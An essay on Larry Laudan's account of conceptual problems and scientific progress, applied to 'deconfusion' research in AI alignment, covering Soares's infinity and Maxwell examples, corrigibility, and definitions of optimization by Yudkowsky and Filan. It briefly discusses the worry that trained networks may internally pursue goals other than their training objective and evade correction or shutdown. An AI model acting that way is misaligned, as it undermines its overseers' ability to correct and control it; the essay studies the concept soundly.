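# Laudan's conceptual problems and deconfusion research in AI alignment

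## Laudan's theory of progress and the idea of deconfusion

The American philosopher of science Larry Laudan (1941–2022) argued in his 1977 book *Progress and Its Problems* that science progresses by solving problems. He counted as problems both open questions about nature and defects in scientists' own theories, such as internal contradictions or vague central terms. On Laudan's account, removing such a defect can be progress even if nobody learns a new fact.

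AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend. Much of it concerns systems that may become more capable than people, because people could find such systems' mistakes hard to correct. Some alignment researchers try to clarify the field's concepts, an activity they call deconfusion. Deconfusion produces definitions, distinctions and sometimes theorems, but seldom predictions that an experiment could test. Laudan's account is a natural standard for judging this work because it counts conceptual work as progress in its own right.

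### Problems and solutions

Most philosophers before Laudan took science to aim at true theories, or at theories ever closer to the truth. In *The Philosophy of Progress*, a reply to critics of the book, Laudan (1981) called that aim irrational because we do not know how to reach it, could not recognize that we had reached it, and cannot even tell whether we are getting closer. He still held that theories are true or false and that scientists mean their talk of unseen entities literally, but he thought that nobody has good grounds for saying which theories are true. He required a rational goal to be both reachable and recognizable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress*, this requirement is too strong, because reasonable indicators that we are approaching a goal are enough to make it worth keeping.

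Laudan thought that scientists can recognize when a problem has been solved. He divided problems into empirical and conceptual ones. An empirical problem is a question about the world that people expect a theory to answer. In *Scientific Rationality and Progress*, Moser (1991) gives the question of how and why heavy bodies fall toward the earth with such regularity as a standard example. The state of affairs need not be real, but scientists must believe it is and, as Koertge (1981) points out in *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality*, feel that it deserves an explanation. A conceptual problem is a defect of a theory itself, such as inconsistency, vagueness or conflict with other accepted ideas.

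Laudan calls an empirical problem unsolved when no theory has solved it, and he does not count it against any particular theory. Once one theory solves it, it becomes an anomaly for every rival that still cannot. Laudan's anomalies need not contradict a theory, as anomalies in the ordinary sense do. A theory can therefore lose standing without any new evidence against it, because a competitor has explained something that it leaves unexplained.

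For Laudan, a theory solves an empirical problem if the theory, together with a description of the starting conditions, entails a statement of the situation that posed the problem (in the book, an approximate statement is enough). The theory does not have to be true. Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy solved the problem of why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, and Newton's theory solved the problem of why the earth is slightly flattened. Laudan observed that working scientists grant both successes, although they regard both theories as false. He set this low standard because he wanted to judge theories by the problems they solve, which would be circular if a theory had to be good before its solutions counted.

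Critics thought Laudan set the bar far too low. Koertge imagined two inmates of a madhouse who have both read Laudan. One wonders why he is Napoleon, and the other explains that Napoleon was the greatest person who ever lived and that the first inmate is too. The first inmate is delighted, and by madhouse standards they have made progress. Laudan replied that scientists have to judge theories by the best methods available at the time, not by whatever method they like. This is fair, but it relies on standards of good method that do not come from counting solved problems. Moser made a closely related objection, that Laudan defined rational choice by progress and progress by adequate solutions, and then needed standards of rationality to say which solutions are adequate.

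The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports an objection by the philosopher Alexander Bird. In the fourteenth century, Nicole Oresme believed that hot goat's blood could split diamonds. If scholars had accumulated "solutions" like this from an entirely false theory, Laudan would have had to call the accumulation progress. The worry applies with some force to any small community whose members share both a puzzle and a sense of what would settle it, and small communities have done most of the work on deconfusion.

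### Accepting a theory and working on it

Laudan mainly appraised research traditions, which are families of theories that share assumptions about what exists and how to study it. Einstein's theory of the photoelectric effect is a single theory, whereas the theory of evolution, in Moser's example, is a family. Nobody can test a tradition directly, so scientists judge it by how well its member theories solve problems. A tradition's deepest assumptions can change. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Change*, Laudan found that some Aristotelians had dropped the doctrine that motion in a void is impossible and some Newtonians no longer required all matter to have inertial mass, and he saw no reason to say that they had left their traditions.

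Laudan also distinguished accepting a theory or tradition, which means treating it as the best available, from pursuing it, which means judging it worth working on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality* summarizes his rules as accepting the tradition that has solved the most problems and pursuing the one that is currently solving them fastest. He wrote that in the sixteenth century it was more rational to accept the astronomy of Ptolemy or Tycho Brahe than that of Copernicus, and that in the 1930s it was irrational to accept Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift. Copernicus's later success does not change this, because what people can rationally accept depends on the evidence and arguments they have at the time. The early Copernicans were still right to pursue the theory.

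This distinction is useful to a field with few settled results, because a line of research can be worth pursuing long before there is good reason to believe its claims. Von Eckardt (1990), in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, criticized Laudan's rule for pursuit with special attention to cognitive science, another young field, when it was still in question whether that field was worth pursuing. The rule also gives little guidance about a tradition too new to have a meaningful rate of progress.

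### Lakatos and novel predictions

Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher at the London School of Economics, defined progress differently. He too judged long-lived units, which he called research programmes. A programme has a hard core of claims that its members protect from refutation, and a belt of auxiliary hypotheses that they adjust when predictions fail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, a programme is progressive only if each new theory produced by these adjustments predicts novel and unexpected facts, and some of those predictions turn out to be true.

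Lakatos (1973), in the radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, gave the example of Edmond Halley, who used observations of a short stretch of a comet's path and Newton's theory to calculate when the comet would return. It did return, after both Halley and Newton had died. In a degenerating programme, by contrast, people invent theories only to accommodate facts they already know. Lakatos's example was Marxism, whose defenders explained the events in Budapest in 1956 and Prague in 1968 only after they happened. He later relaxed the demand for novelty somewhat, so that a known fact could count if it was not among the problems the change in the theory was meant to solve.

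Laudan gave novel predictions no extra credit, partly on historical grounds. He wrote that during many periods scientists did not put much emphasis on a theory's ability to make surprising predictions. His difference from Lakatos matters a great deal for conceptual work, because someone who replaces a muddled definition with a clear one has usually predicted nothing. On Lakatos's test, that work earns no credit until predictions follow from it, while on Laudan's it can earn credit immediately. Laudan also rejected Karl Popper's view that science progresses only when theories gain empirical content, and held that clearing up conceptual problems is central to progress. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, because Laudan's measure of progress counts both empirical and conceptual problems, a change that solves conceptual problems can count as progress even if it leaves the theory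 with less empirical support.

Lakatos's earlier work on mathematics is largely about how concepts get sharper. One of its examples is Euler's conjecture that the number of corners of a polyhedron, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, is always two. A cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives four. Mathematicians can respond by giving up the conjecture or by asking what exactly a polyhedron is. Lakatos thought that they improve their concepts through disputes like this, and that this process is rational. He demanded predictions only from empirical science. Alignment research is partly mathematical and partly empirical, so it is hard to say in advance which of his two standards it should meet.

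### What Soares meant by deconfusion

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group in California, popularized the term "deconfusion". In a 2018 post written with colleagues, its executive director, Nate Soares, said the term means something like making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He contrasted deconfusion with work that tries to improve measures of how robust current AI systems are. Deconfusion could involve more than armchair reasoning, since MIRI was also writing software at the time to test its researchers' intuitions. The definition is informal and doesn't specify how to tell nonsense from sense, so readers have to rely mostly on examples to understand the term.

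The first example is infinity. Soares recalled that his thoughts about it at the age of ten were confused, as were those of the best mathematicians of 1700. He could not see why adding 8 to infinity should still give infinity, or what would happen if one then subtracted infinity from both sides of the equation, which seems to give 8 = 0. By the age of twenty he no longer had this trouble. He was no better a mathematician than those of 1700, or than Georg Cantor, who created the modern theory of infinite sets in the late nineteenth century, but he had learned concepts that they or their successors had worked to develop.

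Cantor's concepts remove the puzzle. He defined two collections as having the same size if their members can be paired off with none left over. Suppose we add eight new objects to the counting numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. We can pair the new objects with the numbers 1 to 8, and each old number *n* with *n* + 8. Nothing is left over, so the enlarged collection is the same size as the original, which is what "8 plus infinity is infinity" means. Subtraction fails because taking infinitely many numbers away from the counting numbers may leave nothing, eight numbers or infinitely many, depending on which ones we take. "Infinity minus infinity" therefore has no single value, and the step to 8 = 0 is not allowed. None of this required observation, and a student can learn it in an afternoon. Soares emphasizes the second point, that once somebody has done the deconfusing, other people can take it over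 without repeating the work.

His second example comes from physics. Michael Faraday discovered a wide range of electromagnetic phenomena, guided by an intuition that he could convey only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work, invented a formal language for it and, according to Soares, expressed those pages in three lines. The example illustrates well how formal statements make an idea easier to communicate. It shows less clearly that clarification is an achievement by itself, because Maxwell's equations also implied that electromagnetic waves travel at the speed of light, and Heinrich Hertz produced such waves in the laboratory in the late 1880s. The case therefore fits Lakatos's theory of progress as well as Laudan's. The infinity example isolates clarification better, but it comes from mathematics, where theories aren't expected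 to make predictions about the world.

Soares also claimed that deconfusion had succeeded in the field of AI risk itself. In 1998, he wrote, conversations about AI risk went in circles, and even people who later became serious thinkers on the subject said things like "the economy is already superintelligent" or "we could just unplug a dangerous machine". By his account, the idea that the risk deserves attention began to spread among machine learning scientists only after its proponents had made their concepts coherent. This order of events may well be right, but it is weak evidence that clearer concepts persuaded the scientists. Machine learning advanced enormously over the same years, and that alone would have made them readier to listen.

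### Why "optimization" and "aiming" seemed too confused

The practical argument for deconfusion concerns AI systems smarter than people. Soares argued that if humans build them, these systems will exert enormous optimization forces on the world, and that the larger the forces, the more precisely researchers have to aim them. He suspected that the existing concepts of "optimization" and "aiming" were inadequate for that precision, even for researchers who cared a great deal about safety. Part of his evidence was that he had to be careful not to talk nonsense when he tried to explain what he meant by the two words, which he took as a sign that he was still confused.

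Engineers often manage without clear concepts. People built useful steam engines before anyone had a science of heat. Soares granted something close to this. Evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding involved. It selected for the spread of genes and produced brains that pursue things merely correlated with that, which is why people enjoy ice cream and use birth control. AI developers could likewise reach very capable systems by trial and improvement, training them to achieve one thing and getting systems that internally aim at another. Soares feared that developers who were still confused could build powerful AI but would be unable to choose what it is aimed at.

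Soares gave an example of this sort of difficulty. The chess program Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo seem unlikely to take over the world, however much computing power they get, partly because they reason only about a board. Some alignment problems appear to arise only when a system reasons about the real world, but Soares could not say exactly what that means. His first idea was that the possibilities such a system considers must literally include reality as it is. That cannot be right, since ancient humans reasoned perfectly well about the world without any idea that physical equations describe it. His second was that the system must build internal models that in some sense are small representations of the whole of reality, but he could not explain why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits should count as one and a chessboard should not. He thought the questions themselves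 were probably confused.

The failed definitions are more persuasive evidence than the introspection, because readers can check the case on which each one fails. But they do not show that safe engineering has to wait for a successful definition. A developer might find a method of aiming AI systems that works well enough in practice and understand only later why it works. Soares argued against relying on this because a failure could be catastrophic, and his argument depends on forecasts about AI as much as on claims about concepts.

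### The question for Laudan's account

Alignment researchers have spent much of their deconfusion effort on three concepts: optimization, goal-directedness and corrigibility. Informally, to optimize is to push the world toward a small set of states, as a chess program pushes a game toward positions in which it has won. A system is goal-directed to the degree that we can explain its behaviour well by saying it pursues a goal. We explain a cat waiting at a mousehole this way, but rarely a stone rolling downhill. An AI system is corrigible if it is disposed to accept correction and shutdown by its overseers. These definitions are easy to follow, and people use the terms without trouble until they try to base an argument or a machine's design on them.

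If researchers succeed in making one of the three exact, have they made progress as a science does, or have they only tidied their vocabulary? Laudan did not write about AI alignment, so applying his account here is an inference from what he wrote about other fields. But he did not limit his account to the sciences. He argued that nothing in their aims and methods is peculiar to them, and that branches of philosophy and history weigh rival doctrines by the same standards and differ from the sciences mainly in how fast they progress.

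The inference faces a difficulty, because for Laudan a conceptual problem is always a problem of some theory and, as Moser reports, does not exist independently of one. When people complained that gravity acts at a distance, they were criticizing an existing theory, Newtonian mechanics. When the word "optimization" is vague, it is less clear which theory has the defect, or what empirical problems that theory has solved. Another difficulty is how to tell whether a clarification has succeeded. Soares conceded in 2018 that the case for his institute's results rested mostly on abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations of what the new understanding made possible.

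## Laudan's kinds of conceptual problem

Newton's contemporaries admired his theory of gravity because it explained so much, but many, including Huygens, Leibniz, Locke and Berkeley, found its basic assumptions obscure. They asked what absolute space was and why physics needed it, how one body could act on another across a distance, and how the theory could fit with an almighty creator. Laudan used this episode in his 1977 book because none of these questions was about an observation. Ma Lei (马雷, 2003) retells it in *“概念问题”的问题* ("Problems with 'conceptual problems'").

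Laudan called questions about the world first-order questions, and questions about whether a theory has good foundations higher-order questions. He concluded from his reading of history that scientists had argued about higher-order questions as often as first-order ones. He considered conceptual problems at least as important as empirical ones, and divided them into internal problems, which arise within one theory, and external problems, which are tensions between a theory and something else that people consider well founded.

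### A conceptual problem needs a theory

An empirical problem can exist before anyone has a theory about it. For example, people could wonder what causes the tides before anyone had a serious answer. Moser reports Laudan's rule, however, that a conceptual problem cannot exist without a theory.

An example from chemistry shows what the rule implies. Many eighteenth-century chemists thought that a burning substance gives off a material called phlogiston. Metals gain weight when they burn, so a few of these chemists suggested that phlogiston had negative weight. They had to explain how anything could weigh less than nothing, and nobody ever did. The problem vanished when chemists gave up phlogiston.

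The rule also implies that a vague word is not by itself a conceptual problem. Cooks have long used "heat" both for how hot a thing is and for how much warmth it takes to get it there, without trouble. The ambiguity became a defect once natural philosophers had theories about how heat passes from one body to another. In the eighteenth century, the Scottish chemist Joseph Black separated temperature from quantity of heat. Likewise, anyone who complains that "optimization" is vague has to name the claims or explanations that the vagueness harms. These need not belong to a finished theory, since Laudan used "theory" for whole families of doctrines as well as specific ones.

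### Inconsistency, vagueness and circularity

A theory is inconsistent if it implies both a statement and its denial. Galileo found an inconsistency in the Aristotelian view that heavier bodies naturally fall faster. Suppose a large stone falls at a speed of eight and a small one at a speed of four, and we tie them together. The small stone should hold the large one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than eight. But the pair weighs more than the large stone alone, so it should also fall faster than eight. An Aristotelian could answer that two stones joined by a string are still two bodies. This avoids the contradiction but concedes that the theory is vague, because it doesn't specify when two things become one.

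Laudan thought vagueness was a matter of degree and that some is unavoidable outside strictly axiomatic theories. In the 1977 book he allowed that a little may be useful, because scientists can often extend a loosely defined theory to new subjects more easily than a rigid one. He objected to vagueness that is systematic or chronic. He cited special relativity as a revolution that depended heavily on removing an ambiguity. Physicists before Einstein spoke of distant events as happening "at the same time" without saying how to establish this. In 1905 Einstein specified a procedure using light signals, and showed that two observers in relative motion who both follow it will disagree about which events are simultaneous.

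A theory is circular if it assumes what it was meant to explain. One of Laudan's cases comes close to this. Michael Faraday wanted to explain electrical forces without action at a distance, and proposed that they pass from each particle of a medium to the next. The American chemist Robert Hare pointed out that the particles do not touch, so each must still act on its neighbour at a distance, though a short one. Nineteenth-century critics made a similar complaint about the kinetic theory of gases. The theory explained the springiness of a gas by the motion of molecules that rebound perfectly from one another, and critics asked why the molecules themselves should be springy.

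These cases suggest that clarifying a theory can involve different kinds of work. Einstein supplied a definition, whereas Hare showed, without supplying one, that an explanation had not removed what it was supposed to remove.

### Conflicts with other accepted ideas

Koertge lists four kinds of doctrine that can create an external conceptual problem for a theory that conflicts with them: a well-tested scientific theory, a cosmological or metaphysical worldview, a theory of knowledge or method, and an ethical theory or ideology. *Concepções de Larry Laudan para o ensino de ciências da natureza* (Goi and Borges, 2024), an account of Laudan for science teachers, uses three headings and counts conflicts with ethics and theology as conflicts with a worldview.

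Copernican astronomy conflicted with another scientific theory, Aristotelian physics, which held that heavy matter moves naturally toward the centre of the universe and rests there, so the earth could not travel around the sun. A conflict like this shows that at least one of the two theories needs to change, but not which one. As Goi and Borges put it, such problems are easier to recognize than to solve. In this case the physics changed, but only after Galileo and others had worked for decades on a new theory of motion.

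Newton's theory of gravity conflicted with a metaphysical worldview held by many natural philosophers of his time, that bodies affect one another only by contact, as the wheels of a clock do. His equations gave the strength of the attraction between the sun and the earth but didn't describe anything passing between them. Newton himself, in a letter to the theologian Richard Bentley, called it absurd that matter should act on distant matter with nothing in between.

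Laudan thought conflicts between scientific theories and theories of method had caused more scientific controversies than any other kind of conceptual problem. In the eighteenth century, many people invoked Newton to argue that natural philosophers should infer their theories from observation and avoid speculating about hidden causes. David Hartley nevertheless explained sensation by vibrations of tiny particles in the nerves, and Georges-Louis Le Sage explained gravity by streams of unseen particles that push bodies together. Neither explanation could be inferred from observation, but Hartley and Le Sage kept their theories and defended a different method, which allowed scientists to propose an unseen cause and then check its consequences. Such conflicts can therefore lead scientists to change the accepted method, and Goi and Borges report that Laudan saw adjustments to either theories or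 methods as a driving force in science.

Laudan's example of a conflict with ideology was the Lysenko affair. Trofim Lysenko, a Soviet agronomist, rejected Mendelian genetics and taught that organisms can pass on characteristics they acquire during their lives. Lysenko's supporters argued that Mendelian genetics contradicted Marxist philosophy. In 1948, with Stalin's backing, they suppressed it in Soviet research and teaching.

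### Contradiction, implausibility and missing support

Two theories can be in tension without contradicting each other. Laudan distinguished five relations between theories: one may imply the other, reinforce it, be merely compatible with it, make it implausible, or contradict it. Moser explains that an external conceptual problem can come from contradiction, from implausibility, or from mere compatibility when one theory should reinforce the other.

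The Copernican case was a contradiction, since the earth cannot both rest at the centre of the universe and circle the sun. Ma describes a conflict between Clausius's second law of thermodynamics, in which the world runs down into disorder, and Darwin's theory of evolution, in which order increases. This conflict fits better under implausibility, because the law rules out a decrease of total disorder only in an isolated system, and the earth receives energy from the sun. Someone who knew only a loose version of the law would find evolution very surprising, but less so after learning the exact statement. Ma credits the chemist Ilya Prigogine with a unified account, in which systems near equilibrium drift toward disorder while systems far from it can develop ordered structures. Explaining how the order arises took some physics, but no new physics was needed to see that the two theories were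 compatible.

Genetics before DNA illustrates missing support. Geneticists in the early twentieth century could predict what proportion of offspring would inherit a trait, but could not say what a gene was made of. Chemistry was compatible with their theory but gave no reason to expect that anything like a gene should exist, and anyone who thought of organisms as chemical systems could see this as a gap.

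According to Ma, the philosopher L. R. Carleton used the same case in 1982 to object to Laudan, arguing that conceptual progress often begins without any recognized problem. Following Stephen Toulmin, Carleton wrote that the biologists who identified genes with DNA faced no crisis or intolerable tension, but hoped to bring biology and physics closer together. Laudan can answer that the distance between the two sciences was itself the problem, because his categories include missing support. But almost any two theories fail to support each other in some respect, and if every such failure is a conceptual problem, then any link between two fields solves one. To keep the category useful, Laudan needs a reason to expect support in the particular case.

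### The list of 1981

Laudan came closer to giving such a reason in a 1981 essay, "A Problem-Solving Approach to Scientific Progress". There he listed four circumstances in which a theory has a conceptual problem:

- It is internally inconsistent, or the mechanisms it postulates are ambiguous.
- It makes assumptions that run counter to other theories or to prevailing metaphysics, or makes claims that prevailing doctrines about knowledge and method cannot justify.
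- It violates principles of its own research tradition.
- It fails to use the concepts of a more general theory to which it should be logically subordinate.

The last item counts a lack of support from a more general theory as a defect. A chemist who explained chemical bonds today without using any concept from quantum mechanics would have a problem even if the explanation contradicted nothing in physics, because chemists take quantum mechanics to govern the behaviour of electrons in atoms. A physicist who ignored the chemist's theory would have no matching problem. A field with no accepted general theory above it therefore cannot have this kind of problem. Ethical and political doctrines, which had caused the most trouble for Laudan in 1977, do not appear by name in the new list.

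Ptolemy's astronomy is an example of a theory that violates its tradition's principles. Greek astronomers assumed that heavenly bodies move uniformly in circles. To fit the observed motions, Ptolemy had planets move at a varying speed that looks uniform only from the equant, a point away from the centre of the circle. The device worked well, but Copernicus objected to it because it broke the rule of uniform circular motion.

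Ma reports that Carleton also cited Thomas Kuhn's remark that no new astronomical discovery had persuaded Copernicus that the old system was inadequate, and took this as more evidence that conceptual change does not need a problem. But Kuhn's remark shows only that Copernicus had no new empirical problem. He did have a conceptual problem, the equant, which he said bothered him.

It can be hard to tell whether a theory's problem is conceptual or empirical. Akeroyd (1993), in *Laudan's Problem Solving Model*, offered a counterexample from chemistry. Between 1840 and 1885 chemists preferred Justus von Liebig's theory of acids, which had three major conceptual problems, to Antoine Lavoisier's, which had one. Lavoisier had held that all acids contain oxygen, so his theory could not explain why compounds of hydrogen with chlorine and similar elements, which contain none, are acids. But why a particular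 substance is an acid seems to be a question about the world. Liebig thought of acids as compounds whose hydrogen a metal can replace, and this covers hydrogen chloride. On Laudan's definitions the difficulty would then be an anomaly for Lavoisier, and the chemists' preference would be less puzzling. The example may be better evidence that problems are hard to classify than that chemists ignored conceptual ones.

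Ma objects instead that Laudan attended only to conflict between theories and neglected how they can come to fit together. Whitt (1988), in *Conceptual dimensions of theory appraisal*, also looked for more positive kinds of conceptual gain, such as the fine-tuning of a theory's concepts.

### Whewell's explication of conceptions

In his 1977 book, Laudan credited William Whewell, the nineteenth-century historian and philosopher of science, with the idea that science progresses by clarifying its concepts. Whewell called this process the explication of conceptions.

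For Whewell, each science depends on a fundamental idea that its practitioners use to organize facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Whewell*, the fundamental idea of mechanics is cause, and the conception of force is a modification of that idea for the special case of motion. Scientists must therefore collect facts and also work out their conceptions clearly enough to bind the facts together. Whewell (1858) argued in *Novum organon renovatum* that they clarify their conceptions mainly through controversy, including controversy about definitions. He did not think the definitions were arbitrary, because people have to choose them with attention to the facts. He also noticed that a false doctrine that once seemed plausible looks impossible after somebody has exposed it. Soares's example of infinity illustrates much the same thing.

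Whewell argued that clarification is always part of discovery, in reply to some contemporaries who held that a science goes through an early metaphysical stage and then leaves it behind for positive knowledge. He wrote that successful discoverers differed from barren speculators in having good metaphysics and binding it to their physics. In 1981, Laudan likewise said that metaphysical concerns have a permanent place in evaluating theories.

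Whewell's second condition is stricter than anything in Laudan's definition of an internal conceptual problem. A person could remove an ambiguity from a theory without connecting the result to any fact, and Laudan would still count one problem fewer. Whewell would want to know which facts the clearer conception helps to bind together. He also thought that some sciences lack observations, while others have plenty of them but lack a sufficiently developed idea. This gives some support to people who want to work on concepts first, but only if they can show that their field already has the observations and lacks the idea.

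### Koertge's objections and Laudan's reply

Laudan claimed that philosophers of science had largely ignored conceptual problems. Koertge thought this was plainly wrong about most of them. Empiricists had always valued clarity and consistency, and it was commonly said that the biggest problem in the physics of Galileo's day was the conflict between the old physics and the new astronomy. Several recent philosophers, including Karl Popper and Joseph Agassi, had written at length about metaphysics in science. She thought they had, if anything, exaggerated its influence.

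Koertge is right that no sensible empiricist was against clarity. But someone can require a theory to be clear before taking it seriously without counting an increase in clarity as progress. Similarly, journal editors require grammatical sentences but do not regard better grammar as a discovery. Laudan claimed that an increase in clarity does count as progress, and Koertge's examples of philosophers who valued clarity do not show that they agreed with him.

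Koertge's deeper objection was that much metaphysical criticism is really logical or empirical criticism. One of her examples is Galileo's argument about tied stones, which may look like metaphysics because it needed no experiment, but which works by deriving a contradiction. Another is Noam Chomsky's attack on B. F. Skinner's theory of language. Chomsky argued, among other things, that words like "stimulus" and "reinforcement" are clear in experiments with rats but become vague when Skinner applies them to conversation. Koertge thought that the criticism left after removing such cases is often only hope or prophecy about which theories will succeed, and she included Einstein's slogan that God does not play dice in that group.

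Laudan answered that she had missed what was new in his account. For Popper and Agassi, metaphysics inspires new theories but plays no part in judging them. When Lakatos called the hard core of a research programme metaphysical, he meant only that the programme's scientists had decided not to let anything refute it. On Laudan's account, scientists judge a theory partly by whether it fits the best available metaphysical views about substance, causation and activity. He named Galileo, Descartes, Newton, Darwin, Einstein and others as scientists who had investigated the metaphysical foundations of their work. He added that in every major scientific revolution, metaphysical concerns had been at least as prominent as evidence.

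That last claim is too strong. Geologists came to accept moving continents in the 1960s largely because of magnetic measurements of the sea floor, and it is hard to find a metaphysical dispute of similar weight in the episode. The case of gravity does support the more modest claim that metaphysics sometimes helps scientists evaluate theories. Critics raised the objection to action at a distance against Newton's theory when it already existed and fitted the observations, so the objection served to evaluate the theory rather than inspire it. Physicists later got used to action at a distance, but general relativity removed it. In that theory, changes in gravity spread no faster than light, and a distant body no longer acts instantly across empty space. The critics had identified a real weakness in Newton's theory, although the mechanisms they proposed in its place were wrong.

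None of this answers the charge of disguise. To explain how an empiricist could give metaphysics such a role, Laudan said that good metaphysics is itself grounded in experience, and gains acceptance to the extent that it makes sense of a wide range of experience. The belief that bodies act only by contact, for example, rested on a great deal of experience with pushing, pulling and collisions. But then a conflict with that belief is an indirect conflict with the experience behind it, which is close to what Koertge was saying. The two disagree less than their tone suggests. Laudan can still say that nobody could have listed the observations behind the belief, so scientists had to argue about the belief itself.

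### Ideology and the Lysenko case

Conflicts with ideology alarmed Koertge most. She read Laudan as saying that scientists may properly give a theory low marks for contradicting an ideology that is well entrenched and good at solving problems. Since Laudan required so little of a solution, many ideologies would qualify. It would then have been rational, at least to some extent, to discredit Galileo, Darwin and Mendel because powerful doctrines opposed them.

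Goi and Borges point out that Laudan did not want scientists to abandon every theory that conflicts with a worldview, because they would lose a lot of problem-solving ability. For Laudan, such a conflict counts against a theory but has to be weighed with everything else. Koertge objects to counting it against the theory at all.

Laudan replied that theological, social and political doctrines count only to the extent that they are empirically well founded, and that each of them had been at some points in history. He probably had in mind cases like that of the early nineteenth century, when many naturalists thought that the fit between organisms and their surroundings was strong evidence of a designer, so a theory without a designer had to explain the fit in another way. He also said in the reply that the career advantages of following Lysenko in Stalin's Russia were not a sound reason for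 accepting Lysenko's theories.

The remark about careers deals with opportunists, but not with a sincere Marxist who rejected Mendel because genetics seemed to contradict a philosophy that the Marxist thought had explained a great deal of history. How we judge that case depends on what "well founded" means. In Koertge's summary of the book, a conflict matters if people *believe* the other doctrine to be rationally well founded, whereas in the reply the doctrine has to *be* well founded. The second version is much better because it lets us say that Soviet philosophy had earned no authority over heredity, whatever its adherents believed. But it needs a standard for judging doctrines that does not come from the people who hold them. Laudan's appeal to the best methods of the time is little help, because in the Soviet Union of 1948 what counted as good method was also in dispute.

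The stricter version is the right one for external conceptual problems in any young field. If a community's conviction were enough to make a doctrine well founded, its members could create conceptual problems for other people's theories just by believing something firmly.

### Krips on conflicts with method

Krips (1980), in *Some Problems for "Progress and Its Problems"*, argued that some of Laudan's claims only seemed new. He disputed that a theory can be in trouble because it conflicts with a non-scientific theory that people regard as rational. He also objected to treating conflicts with theories of method as a separate category, and Ma sets out that argument step by step.

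Krips takes a theory of method to contain a statement of the aims of science, rules for inferring theories from evidence, and an account of what a proper explanation is. A scientific theory can clash with these in two ways. First, there may be no sound rule of inference that leads from the available evidence to the theory. In that case it isn't rational to believe the theory, as empiricists have always said. Second, the theory may fail to explain or predict. Whether this makes it less acceptable depends on what we mean by accepting a theory. If we mean treating it as useful or worth more work, traditional philosophers would agree that the failure makes it less acceptable. If we mean believing it to be true, the failure counts against it only for somebody who also thinks that true theories explain or predict. That is a metaphysical principle, so the theory conflicts with a worldview, which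 Laudan listed as a separate kind of conceptual problem.

Krips supported the last step with Einstein's attitude to quantum theory. Einstein thought the theory defective because it was not deterministic and so, by his standard, did not really explain. But he judged it incomplete rather than false, and did not conclude that its predictions were wrong. He expected a deeper, deterministic theory to underlie it, as Newtonian mechanics underlies the statistical theory of heat.

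The argument is neat, but it leaves out acceptance in Laudan's sense, which does not require grounds for belief. Einstein could consistently hold that quantum theory predicted accurately and that its failure to explain counted against it as an account of nature. The cases of Hartley and Le Sage are also difficult for Krips. Traditional empiricists could say that the accepted rules of inference did not support Hartley's and Le Sage's theories, but they would find it harder to say why the rules should have been open to revision because of those theories.

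Krips did grant that Laudan had set traditional philosophers a serious challenge. As Ma reports it, a theory that fails to explain or predict is useless for the aims of science, and these philosophers need to explain why scientists have thought this makes a theory worse as knowledge than being useless for other purposes does. Krips thought that Laudan could not explain this either.

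## Vagueness in the concept of optimization

Neural networks are programs whose behaviour comes from a very large number of adjustable parameters. A training procedure changes the parameters step by step so that the network scores better on some objective, and everyone agrees that this procedure optimizes. Alignment researchers worry that the trained network may itself optimize, and for something other than the training objective, a claim that depends more on the word "optimization" than any other in their field.

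To check this claim for a particular network, we need to know what optimizing is. A chess program that compares thousands of moves optimizes, and a stone lying on a beach does not. Other cases are harder to classify. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle much more reliably than chance would. A liver keeps its owner alive and earning money. Evolution produced eyes without intent, and a trained network can name the objects in photographs. Between 2008 and 2020, several people tried to define optimization precisely enough to settle such cases.

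### Counting the better outcomes

Most of the later discussion starts from a measure that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed in a blog post (*Measuring Optimization Power*, 2008). He ranks all possible outcomes by how much the supposed optimizer prefers them, then finds the share that are at least as good as the outcome it reached. Optimization power, in bits, is the negative base-two logarithm of that share, so each additional bit halves the share.

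Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes and a process reaches the fourth best. Four outcomes, or 1/256 of the total, are at least that good, so the process has exerted 8 bits of optimization. But outcomes are rarely equally likely, so Yudkowsky weighted them by their probability in the absence of optimization. If the best four outcomes would have had half the probability anyway, the process has exerted only 1 bit by reaching the same outcome. Measuring optimization therefore requires first deciding what would have happened without it.

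Another difficulty is that the measure needs a preference ordering. Any sequence of 30 coin flips is the best possible result for a mind that wanted exactly that sequence, so it would score 30 bits. Yudkowsky answered that we should attribute a preference only if doing so shortens our total description of what we observe, even after we count the description of the preference itself, and only if there is no better description that doesn't mention optimization. If a coin always lands heads, we gain nothing by saying that it wants to. Attributing a preference helps when we can predict a result but not the steps toward it, as when a friend drives us to the airport through an unfamiliar city.

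Readers of the post raised two objections that still matter. One was that the measure ignores the number of attempts. Someone who blindly tries combinations will eventually open a lock with a million of them, achieving about 20 bits without any skill. Yudkowsky said in the discussion that he wanted to measure the size of the target, not how hard it is for a particular kind of search to find. The other objection was to his remark that highly optimized events are strong evidence of an optimizer. The number of bits does not settle whether anything is optimizing. If we know that any optimizer present would achieve at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits is evidence that there is no optimizer, even though chance produces a result that good only once in 1,024 tries.

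### The bottle cap and the liver

Filan (2018), in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, worried that programmers would create optimizers without realizing it. He wanted a definition that people could apply by examining an algorithm, ideally before running it. He criticized definitions under which a system optimizes an objective to the extent that the objective does much better than it would if the system were absent or behaved randomly, and he counted Yudkowsky's definition among them.

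His first counterexample, which came largely from the alignment researcher Abram Demski, was the bottle cap. Without the cap, the water would evaporate or spill, so by the "better than if absent" test, the cap optimizes for water in the bottle. But the cap is only a rigid object that somebody designed for that purpose.

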